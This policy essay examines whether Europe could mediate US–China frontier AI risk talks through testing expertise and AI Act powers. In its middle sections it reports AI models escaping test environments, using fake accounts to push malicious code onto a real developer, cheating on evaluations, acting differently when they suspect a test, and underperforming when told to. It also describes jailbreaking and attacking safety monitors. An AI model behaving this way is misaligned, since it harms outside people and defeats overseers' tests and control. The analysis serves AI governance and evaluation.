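# Technical expertise as a source of European standing in frontier AI risk diplomacy

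## What does a mediator on AI risk need to know?

In frontier AI risk diplomacy, governments try to agree on how to handle the dangers of the most capable AI models. The United States and China build almost all of those models, and so far they agree on little. At the first AI dialogue of their current talks, in September 2026, the American side proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that touch national security, as Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), when the two presidents met in Shenzhen two months later, Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for the technology to stay under human control.

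Rivals sometimes turn to a mediator, a third party that helps them reach or keep an agreement. Europe is a candidate, and its chances depend on how much it knows about frontier AI models and whether Washington and Beijing would believe it. A body has technical credibility to the degree that other parties accept its technical findings without redoing the work, and many competent bodies lack it.

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the most capable level available at a given time. The EU's AI Act uses a broader term, general-purpose AI model, for a model that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other firms can build into many products. In the Act, systemic risk is a large-scale risk arising from the capabilities of the most advanced of these models. The standard example is help with making a biological weapon. Nobody can yet identify such risks by inspecting a model's inner workings.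 The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) judges the available techniques inadequate for verifying those workings to another party. People therefore learn about a model's dangers mostly through model evaluation, a structured test of what the model can do, how it tends to behave and whether its safeguards hold.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which dates from July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they meet the Act's duties. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, often before their release, but has no power to impose decisions. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers.

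### Which Europe?

The meaning of "Europe" matters more here than in most diplomacy, because the regulator is in the EU and the best-connected testers are in the UK. The EU has the AI Act, the AI Office and a large market. It comes close to what *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) calls an AI middle power, a jurisdiction that has no frontier developer but whose market or regulation gives it some influence over how others deploy their models. Continental Europe also includes Switzerland and other non-members, which add researchers and a diplomatic tradition, but this wider group has no common regulator.

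Europe's expertise depends most on whether Britain is included. Britain is outside the AI Act, and its institute, AISI, has access that nobody else in Europe has. Marta Granados Hernández writes for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that AISI was the only non-American body given access to assess Claude Mythos, a model that its American developer, Anthropic, had judged too dangerous to release. She counts more than 30 frontier models that AISI has evaluated. Including Britain thus gives Europe far more hands-on knowledge, but also a tester whose partnership with Washington rests on the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance, a fact Beijing can hardly overlook. Without Britain, Europe has legal powers and must show that it can learn as much by using them. From here on, "Europe" means the EU and its member states, and Britain and Switzerland are named separately.

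### Convening, proposing terms, checking facts

A mediator on AI risk could bring the parties together, propose terms, or check facts they dispute. Each job requires much more technical knowledge than the one before.

Convening talks requires less technical knowledge than any other mediating role. Zartman and Touval (1985), in *International Mediation*, drew on eight case studies, including Soviet mediation between India and Pakistan and the work of the Red Cross. They call the lightest role the communicator, who carries messages between parties that dare not contact each other and needs tact above all. American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and the Swiss did not need to know how to train a model. But the channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic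 Complexities* attributes this mainly to staffing, because generalist diplomats and security officials ran the channel without the institutions that understand frontier models. A convener should therefore at least know whom to invite, which is difficult because the two countries organize this expertise differently. CAISI is an agency with its own testers, while CnAISDA, the nearest Chinese equivalent, is a network that runs no tests itself, although several of its member institutions do.

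A mediator who proposes terms needs to know more. Zartman and Touval call this mediator a formulator, someone who thinks of solutions that the parties cannot because they are bound by their earlier commitments. In AI, the formulator has to know which promises can be verified. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks that outsiders can verify, now or soon, how much computing power a developer uses, where the hardware is and whether the developer followed its safety-testing protocol. It therefore makes sense to draft a clause requiring notice before a very large training run, but not one about what a model "intends". A small staff with good advisers could learn this much. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a similar formula to the UN Security Council. Countries would start with something they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons,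 and then build ways for governments to verify each other's commitments.

Zartman and Touval's roles for a mediator do not include checking facts. In their third role, the manipulator, the mediator uses its own weight and resources to push the parties into a deal. In most conflicts, a mediator knows less about the parties' secrets than they do and learns only what they choose to tell it. Frontier models differ because even their makers only partly understand them, so a good enough tester can discover something that neither side knew. According to the CEPA article, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and these were fixed before OpenAI released the model.

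The discovery may not give the tester any influence. Zartman and Touval trace a mediator's leverage to the parties' need for a solution, the mediator's ability to shift its support towards one side, and side payments such as economic aid. The need for a solution mattered most in the cases they studied, and a mediator could intensify that need but not create it. By that reasoning, a European finding about a dangerous model would give Europe influence only if Washington or Beijing wanted an answer and could not produce one that the other would believe.

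### An invented dispute over a bioweapon

Suppose a company in country A sells access to a new model, and country B's intelligence service concludes that the model gives real help to anyone trying to make a bioweapon. B demands that A withdraw it. A replies that the model only repeats what is in any university library. Neither trusts the other's assessment, so they turn to an institute in country C.

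The institute needs more access to the model than a customer's account provides. It has to test both the version on sale and one with the safeguards switched off, because the safeguards may be the only thing hiding the capability, and determined users sometimes get round them. It also needs proof that the model it is testing is the one customers use, and hard questions about pathogens, some of the best of which may be classified. A's company will worry about its trade secrets, while A will worry about its security. A similar dispute already exists. Chinese researchers argue that nobody can assess a system properly without access to it, and Asia Society notes that Washington easily reads this as pressure for sensitive American technology.

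Confidential computing, a feature of the newest chips, offers a partial solution. Two parties review and agree on code, then run it on inputs that each keeps private, in this case A's model and the institute's questions. Each learns only the result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that the method would be secure against every state's capabilities. Rivals could go further and run such computations in a data centre that both have verified. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford, describes such a scheme as possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

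The answer can also depend heavily on the choice of test. "Real help" here means uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than with the internet alone. Two studies from February 2026 measured uplift for novices in biology and got very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave participants problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, where the models helped novices get further through the protocols but did not raise the share who finished. B would cite the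 computer study and A the laboratory trial, and both citations would be accurate.

Suppose the institute chooses the laboratory, with 60 novices in each group. Six (10%) finish without the model and nine (15%) finish with it. The difference of 5 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −7 to +17, so the result is compatible with the model giving no help and with it more than doubling the number of people who succeed. A sees no proven effect, while B sees a danger that nobody has ruled out. Better statistics will not settle this disagreement, and a larger trial might take longer than the crisis allows. Before the trial, the institute has to get both governments to agree on how large an effect matters, whether the imagined attacker is a novice or a trained biologist, and who gets the benefit of the doubt.

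It must also judge how well its volunteers used the model. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models working alone often outscored the novices they were assisting, so a weak result may only mean that people asked the wrong questions. Results also become outdated as models improve. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, which are far less capable than those on sale in late 2026, so it is poor evidence about A's new product.

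Last, the institute has to decide what to disclose. B wants enough detail to believe the answer, but full detail would amount to a recipe and a guide to defeating A's safeguards. One solution is to publish the method and whether the model crossed the agreed threshold, and to let scientists from both sides watch the trial. B would still have to trust what it cannot see. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) offers some theoretical support for withholding information. It shows mathematically that mediators who can only make recommendations may do as well as arbitrators who can enforce decisions, because mediators can avoid revealing to a strong side that its opponent is weak.

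A would-be fact-checker therefore faces four tests:

- **Access to models**, including versions without safeguards and proof of which version is on sale.
- **Ability to check claims**, which means staff who can design a trial and notice a bad one, where a reader of developers' reports could not.
- **Independence** from the developer and from both governments, in money, people and intelligence ties.
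- **Acceptance by both sides**, preferably before anyone knows the result.

A convener can manage with acceptance by the parties alone, while someone who proposes terms also needs a modest amount of technical ability. AISI has good access and ability, but there is much less evidence that the parties would accept its findings. Herbie Bradley, who helped set it up, can imagine safety warnings about catastrophic risks reaching China, but accepting a British verdict on an American model would be a much bigger step for Beijing.

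### Expertise, neutrality or power

Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that when great powers cannot credibly verify each other's AI, authority passes to whoever runs trusted audits and certification, and that a middle power with enough technical capacity can take that role. Tran compares this with drug regulation, where regulators relied on clinical trials and later monitoring without fully understanding how a medicine works. The paper's cases are weaker than its theory, because none of the countries it describes certified one superpower's model to the other. South Korea won exemptions from American chip controls for its factories in China, Singapore wrote a governance framework that industry groups adopted, and India moved the G20's discussion of AI towards development. Tran also concedes that the paper underemphasises the EU.

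Others put neutrality first. *Middle powers in AI governance*, a forum post, suggests that such countries could provide neutral ground for talks between the AI superpowers, a role that would require almost no technical expertise. Scholars of mediation put less weight on neutrality. Princen (1992), in *Intermediaries in International Conflict*, counts as intermediaries both neutrals and "principals", third parties with a stake of their own. Zartman and Touval go further, arguing that the parties care more about whether a mediator can bring about an acceptable outcome than about its impartiality. The United States accepted Algeria as a go-between in the Iranian hostage crisis because the Algerians could reach people close to Ayatollah Khomeini. Pakistan accepted Soviet mediation in 1966 because the Soviet Union's close relationship with India meant it might be able to win India's agreement.

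This probably holds for convening and for proposing terms, but it applies poorly to checking facts. Zartman (2008), in *Bias, Prenegotiation and Leverage in Mediation*, adds that even a biased mediator must be trustworthy and communicate reliably, and a fact-checker's usefulness depends mostly on that condition. A mediator friendly to Washington might secure an American signature, but few people in Beijing would believe its finding that an American model is harmless. The Red Cross shows that a neutral body's approval can be valuable, yet Zartman and Touval observe that its limited leverage suffices because humanitarian questions seldom touch governments' vital interests. The same leverage may not suffice for frontier AI, which both Washington and Beijing treat as a vital interest.

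The view least favourable to Europe is that only states with frontier developers count. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes the United States and China the initial members of its governing council and supports each one's own efforts to verify compliance. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, argues that other countries cannot steer American or Chinese development, and that a developer who finds EU rules too burdensome will enlist the US administration against them. Rivals have also done the technical work themselves. In 1988, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested seismic methods for checking a nuclear test treaty while they went on competing in weapons. Being an effective mediator may not win Europe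 mandates either. *Who Mediates?*, a statistical study of mediation from 1950 to 1990, found that a mediator's effectiveness did not explain how many mandates it received, and that American hegemony was the most important structural factor. That study covered military conflicts, though, and in a dispute over frontier AI the United States is likely to be one of the parties.

Leicht's argument concerns steering the great powers against their will, whereas a mediator works only with their consent. The harder objection is that they may never consent. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) treats a trusted inspector who shares only high-level findings as the ideal, but proposes using mechanisms on AI chips instead, because a body that all major powers would trust is extremely difficult to find or create. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for such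 hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. Working chips could attest that a test in the bioweapon dispute ran as agreed, but A and B would still have to agree on which test to run and what its result meant.

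## What do the British and American institutes learn by testing models?

In the hypothetical bioweapon dispute, country C's institute needed people who could test the model and access to it. AISI in London and CAISI in Washington have both, so they set the standard for any European claim to expertise.

### How an evaluation works

A model evaluation starts with a threat model, which describes who might do harm, how they would do it and what currently stops them. For cyber attacks, it might describe a criminal with a few months' training who can get into one computer at a company but no further. The test has to measure uplift, which in this case means whether an AI model would help that person get further.

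The evaluators then write tasks that stand in for the threat. In the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the simplest tasks are questions and puzzles that a computer can grade. Some are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to extract a hidden piece of data from a protected system. In longer tasks, the model has to produce a complete piece of work, such as a laboratory protocol, or attack a mock computer network over many steps. The institute normally runs each task ten times per model, because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. But if a model's true success rate on a task is 50%, the standard error over ten attempts is still about 16 percentage points, so an average over many tasks is much more informative than the score on any one.

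The next step is elicitation, the attempt to draw out everything the model can do. A model that fails a task in a chat window may manage it with a scaffold, software that gives it a search tool, somewhere to run code and a way to break the task into parts. AISI found that the best scaffolds in late 2024 raised the average success rate on a public set of software problems by almost 40%. AISI also warned in July 2026 that tests with small computing budgets understate what models can do in cyber attacks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A regulator that had the model but little money to run it would therefore tend to judge it safer than it is.

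A model's test score is hard to interpret without a human baseline. People with relevant PhDs scored 38% on AISI's own biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions, with more than 280 questions in each subject. By 2025 the best model scored about 60% higher than the biologists, or roughly 61% of the available marks, which would look mediocre without the baseline. But the score only measures how well a model answers questions. The same models struggled to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish, sometimes because they joined the pieces in the wrong order.

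Evaluators test the safeguards separately, by attacking them. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts trying to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they turned to a custom algorithm. One measure of a safeguard is how long such experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules. That time rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI has still found a way through the safeguards of every system it has tested. In February 2026 it also announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the hours experts need may be a poor guide to what a well-equipped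 attacker would need.

Finally, the evaluators write up their findings, usually in more than one version. The developer needs enough detail to repair the safeguards, while the public gets less. AISI does not publish the details of its high-risk tasks, and its trends report pools results and avoids comparing particular models or companies. The report is useful to a minister who wants to know how fast the technology is moving, but it would not help two governments that disagree about one product.

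### AISI's resources and findings

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. The British government calls AISI's testing team the largest in any government-backed AI body. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. CEPA credits this recruitment with helping to win AI companies' trust. It lists agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all of which have given AISI models to test before release.

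The trends report drew on two years of work. Models' success rate on cyber tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year's experience rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to about 50% in 2025. That year, a model for the first time completed a cyber task that normally requires more than ten years' experience. The success rate on software tasks that would take a person over an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. In simplified tests of self-replication, where a model tries to copy itself onto other computers, the success rate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI had seen no model attempt this unprompted.

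These figures describe models that are now more than a year old. In the trends report, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks a model could finish alone was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026, according to AISI's list of its publications, that length was doubling every few months, and recent models had exceeded the earlier trend. Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in April, was much better than its predecessors at multi-step simulated attacks. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of these simulations.

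Much of the 2026 work is about how models behave when left to act alone, whereas the earlier reports were mostly about what models could do. In July AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. That month it also described attacking the monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own systems, which it could hardly have done without the companies' help. In September it found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks corrupt software that the real target relies on.

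In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access and the cyber safeguards off, and discovered by accident that the model went outside the exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The model used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code, as reported in XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

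The AI Security Institute (AISI) stopped its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes it made before restarting: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring of tests and a review of test design. AISI resumed most testing around the start of October, about two months after disclosing the incident, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A new European testing laboratory would need equally strong containment from its first day, and an escape during a test of an American or Chinese model would itself be a diplomatic incident.

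### CAISI and the June 2026 order

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it a new name and describes it as the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial systems. CAISI's first two testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, and it has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

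CAISI's testing terms come close to what country C's institute needed. CAISI can test a model before and after release, and the developer may supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* gives CAISI's own count of more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the testing focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, much the same areas that AISI covers in its work on dangerous capabilities.

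The British and American institutes also work together. They agreed in April 2024 to share research, model access and staff, and later that year they jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of a Chinese model, Kimi K3. Sharing saves effort, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between two teams that had worked separately, and a sceptic in Beijing could fairly count them as less than two independent sources.

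A presidential order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), added another channel. It tells several departments to create a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyber attacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. This limited release may come well before the public one. The order is narrower than the pre-release review of frontier models that some accounts describe.

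The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or permit. The threshold does not cover biology, so a model that could help with a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not meet it. NIST's director has only a consultative role, through the Commerce Department, and the order does not mention CAISI. Davis Wright Tremaine thought the government might still build on CAISI's existing tests, which would make sense because CAISI already has the agreements and the staff.

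Outsiders have little way of knowing whether that happened. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework but did not disclose the document, the measurements or the starting date, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In the meantime, an NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. Some members of Congress attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc", according to Tucker (2026) in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*.

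### Why outsiders might doubt the results

Both institutes depend on the goodwill of developers, who can refuse a test, delay it or offer a weaker version of the model. This gives the institutes a motive to soften their criticism. AISI shows little sign of doing so, since it reports vulnerabilities in every system it examines and published its unflattering result on GPT-6 Astra under the model's name. But outsiders cannot see which tests never took place. CAISI's renegotiated agreements also show that the terms of voluntary access can change with the government.

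Secrecy is harder to criticise, since some test details are dangerous in themselves, but readers who cannot see the tasks have to rely on the reputation of whoever wrote them. Both institutes' ties to national security hurt that reputation abroad. AISI's interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies also work closely with the institute, according to a UK government factsheet. These links bring in knowledge of real attackers that a university laboratory would lack, but they add to the doubts that Beijing already has because of Britain's Five Eyes membership. CEPA reports similar doubts around the world, where governments do not want to depend on classified American assessments.

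A newer weakness, which would affect a neutral tester just as much, is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In April 2026 AISI put an AI agent into a sealed test environment and asked what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified AISI and one of its human operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

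The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. Because so few cases remain, testers can hardly compare how the model acts when it does and does not suspect a test. They detect these suspicions partly by reading the model's written reasoning, but the institute also found that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down.

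A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion, as the forum writer cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states and judged that awareness of testing had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

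A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the pattern holds more widely, a clean result from an obvious test would be weak evidence of how a model behaves outside tests.

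AISI and Anthropic investigated the Mythos 5 incident separately and, according to XenoSpectrum, both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about why newer models did better. The newer models might have had better training, or they might have noticed that they were being tested. Both bodies had more access to the evidence than any mediator is likely to get.

AISI researchers re-created the incident in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think that nothing is real.

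That advice makes sense, but it only works in one direction, because bad behaviour under test still counts against a model while good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. Tests of capability are more reliable when the model succeeds, since a model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. A model that fails may have held back. AISI's trends report found that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when told to, but found no evidence yet of their doing so spontaneously. This is a problem for diplomacy because a mediator would often have to tell one government that the other's model is safe, and evaluation awareness weakens that kind of finding most.

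### Can the EU borrow this knowledge?

Since AISI already tests models, Brussels might simply ask for the results. *Looking Ahead*, an Oxford policy brief by Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), examines how AISI and the EU's AI Office could work together. By March 2025, when the brief came out, AISI had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office none. The brief proposes that the two jointly test models already on the market, recognise each other's results, agree who evaluates which systems and share their tools. It recommends that they work separately when a test requires highly sensitive information or special access to a model.

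Unfortunately, the work it sets aside is the work the EU most needs. Anyone can pay to use a released model, but AISI also has early access, versions without safeguards and tasks too dangerous to publish, which the EU mostly lacks. The EU still had to wait for Mythos after AISI had tested it. Thurnherr and colleagues identify three differences between the institutions as obstacles: AISI holds companies' proprietary information, the AI Office is a regulator, and each has its own relationship with defence agencies.

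The regulator's role is probably the hardest of these obstacles to overcome. Companies lend AISI unreleased models partly because AISI cannot punish them for what it finds. If AISI passed its findings to an office that can impose fines, companies might lend less, and Britain would lose access without the EU gaining much. Getting the companies' consent would solve this for individual results. Limiting the exchange to methods and to models already on sale would also solve it, and is roughly what the brief recommends.

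The two sides do not appear to have gone even that far. The AI Security Institute's list of publications up to late October 2026 includes a joint statement with Germany from June, a closer partnership with Australia from May, and the announcement of its 2024 collaboration with Inria, the French computer science institute. The list includes no agreement with the AI Office. The two do meet in an international network of such institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, of which the EU was a founding member in 2024. The network met in Seoul in July 2026 to discuss good practice in evaluation. Such discussions help the EU learn how to test models, but they fall far short of sharing results on an unreleased model.

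AISI's testing software, Inspect, is open source, as are many of its evaluations, so the AI Office could rerun those evaluations on released models and check whether it gets the same results. This would be more useful for diplomacy than passing on British reports. A European official who took an AISI finding to Beijing could not answer detailed questions about it and would be vouching for a Five Eyes partner's work. If the official's own staff had repeated the test, the official could answer more of those questions and cite European results.

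Some of this testing requires no permission, because anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and remove its safeguards. AISI found in July 2026 that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. European testers could practise on models like these while the harder argument over early access continues.

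## What can the EU learn by legal compulsion?

AISI depends on developers' consent, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand documents and model access from any company that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It can fine companies that refuse. The companies' duties began a year earlier, but the Commission could not investigate, order changes or impose fines until August 2026, as Tech Policy Press explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. By early December the Commission had made little use of the new powers, so most of the evidence about what they can reveal still comes from the legal texts.

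### From a compute estimate to a fine

The AI Office first has to know which models to watch. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, a model presents systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train it. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it is as capable or has a comparable impact.

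Developers often estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a piece of text, usually a bit shorter than a word. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, about two when the model processes the token and about four when the training software works out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 10% below the 10²⁵ threshold.

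That developer might still be over the threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also count the compute a developer spends on generating private training data, including data it throws away. Suppose a model of the same size generated 10 trillion tokens of text, and the developer kept only the best trillion. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵. Compute spent on safety tests does not count. The developer holds the records behind this calculation, so a company near the threshold has some room to understate its total. This hardly matters for the largest developers, because their models are well past the threshold.

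Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Companies set aside computing power long before they use it, so the guidelines expect them to estimate a model's training compute before the main training run starts. The Commission may therefore hear of a model months before anyone can test it. It receives only a compute figure to two significant digits and an explanation of how the company estimated it. Still, the EU already operates, for models headed for the European market, something close to the advance-notice clause that a mediator might propose to Washington and Beijing. A developer may argue that its model is an exception, but it must supply the evidence, and the Commission does not accept planned safeguards as a reason.

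The EU can also learn from developers' own documentation. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it and to give the AI Office the documentation on request, with some exceptions for open-source models. Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Companies that have signed the Code of Practice's safety chapter put much of this information into a Model Report. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of human control among the systemic risks. The guidelines treat a model copying its own parameters out of the company as an incident that the developer must report.

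If a company's documentation leaves questions open, *Article 91* lets the European Commission request any further information necessary to judge whether the company complies with the Act. The Commission can fine the company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, and the company remains responsible for answers its lawyers write. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the enforcement system. Testers that rely on voluntary cooperation, such as AISI, lack this power, and a developer that doesn't tell AISI about an embarrassing internal test breaks no comparable rule.

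According to the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, the AI Office may then test a model directly, either because the information it has received is insufficient to judge compliance or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. Investigations of systemic risk usually follow an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Office. Before any evaluation, the Office must consult a board of member states, and it may hire outside experts to do the work.

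The Commission adopted detailed rules for these evaluations in July 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), its source code and the infrastructure it runs on. This access can match or exceed what the developer's own employees have. Evaluators may ask to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. The developer may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the test, and the Commission can make it switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators did. That would help keep test questions secret from the developer, which might otherwise train its next model on them.

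Country C's institute in the bioweapon dispute would have welcomed these terms. The regulation does not mention a version of the model without safeguards, but a developer whose own staff use one would struggle to argue that the Commission cannot have it. To judge whether an outside expert is independent, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares ownership, staff or resources with a developer, and any contract the expert has had with one in at least the previous 12 months. Applied strictly, these criteria could count against many of the people who know the models best.

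Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin if there is initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A company racing to release the next frontier model might still decide that a late release would cost it more.

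### The Hugging Face case and the research exemption

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". AISI does much of its most valuable work during that period. It is unclear whether the EU has the right to demand anything at that stage, and an accident in the summer of 2026 led to an active dispute over the question.

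In July, AI agents running on OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, which the Office found insufficient. The Office then sent formal requests for information. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, told the scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page describes this as a special meeting on incidents in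 which people lost control of models.

Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisation based in the EU. Its spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

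Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) pointed out that it was unclear from the start whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

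I find the second view more persuasive for a model that was already on sale, because the exemption covers only the time before release. One of the two OpenAI models may have been on sale already, since *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) calls it the company's flagship.

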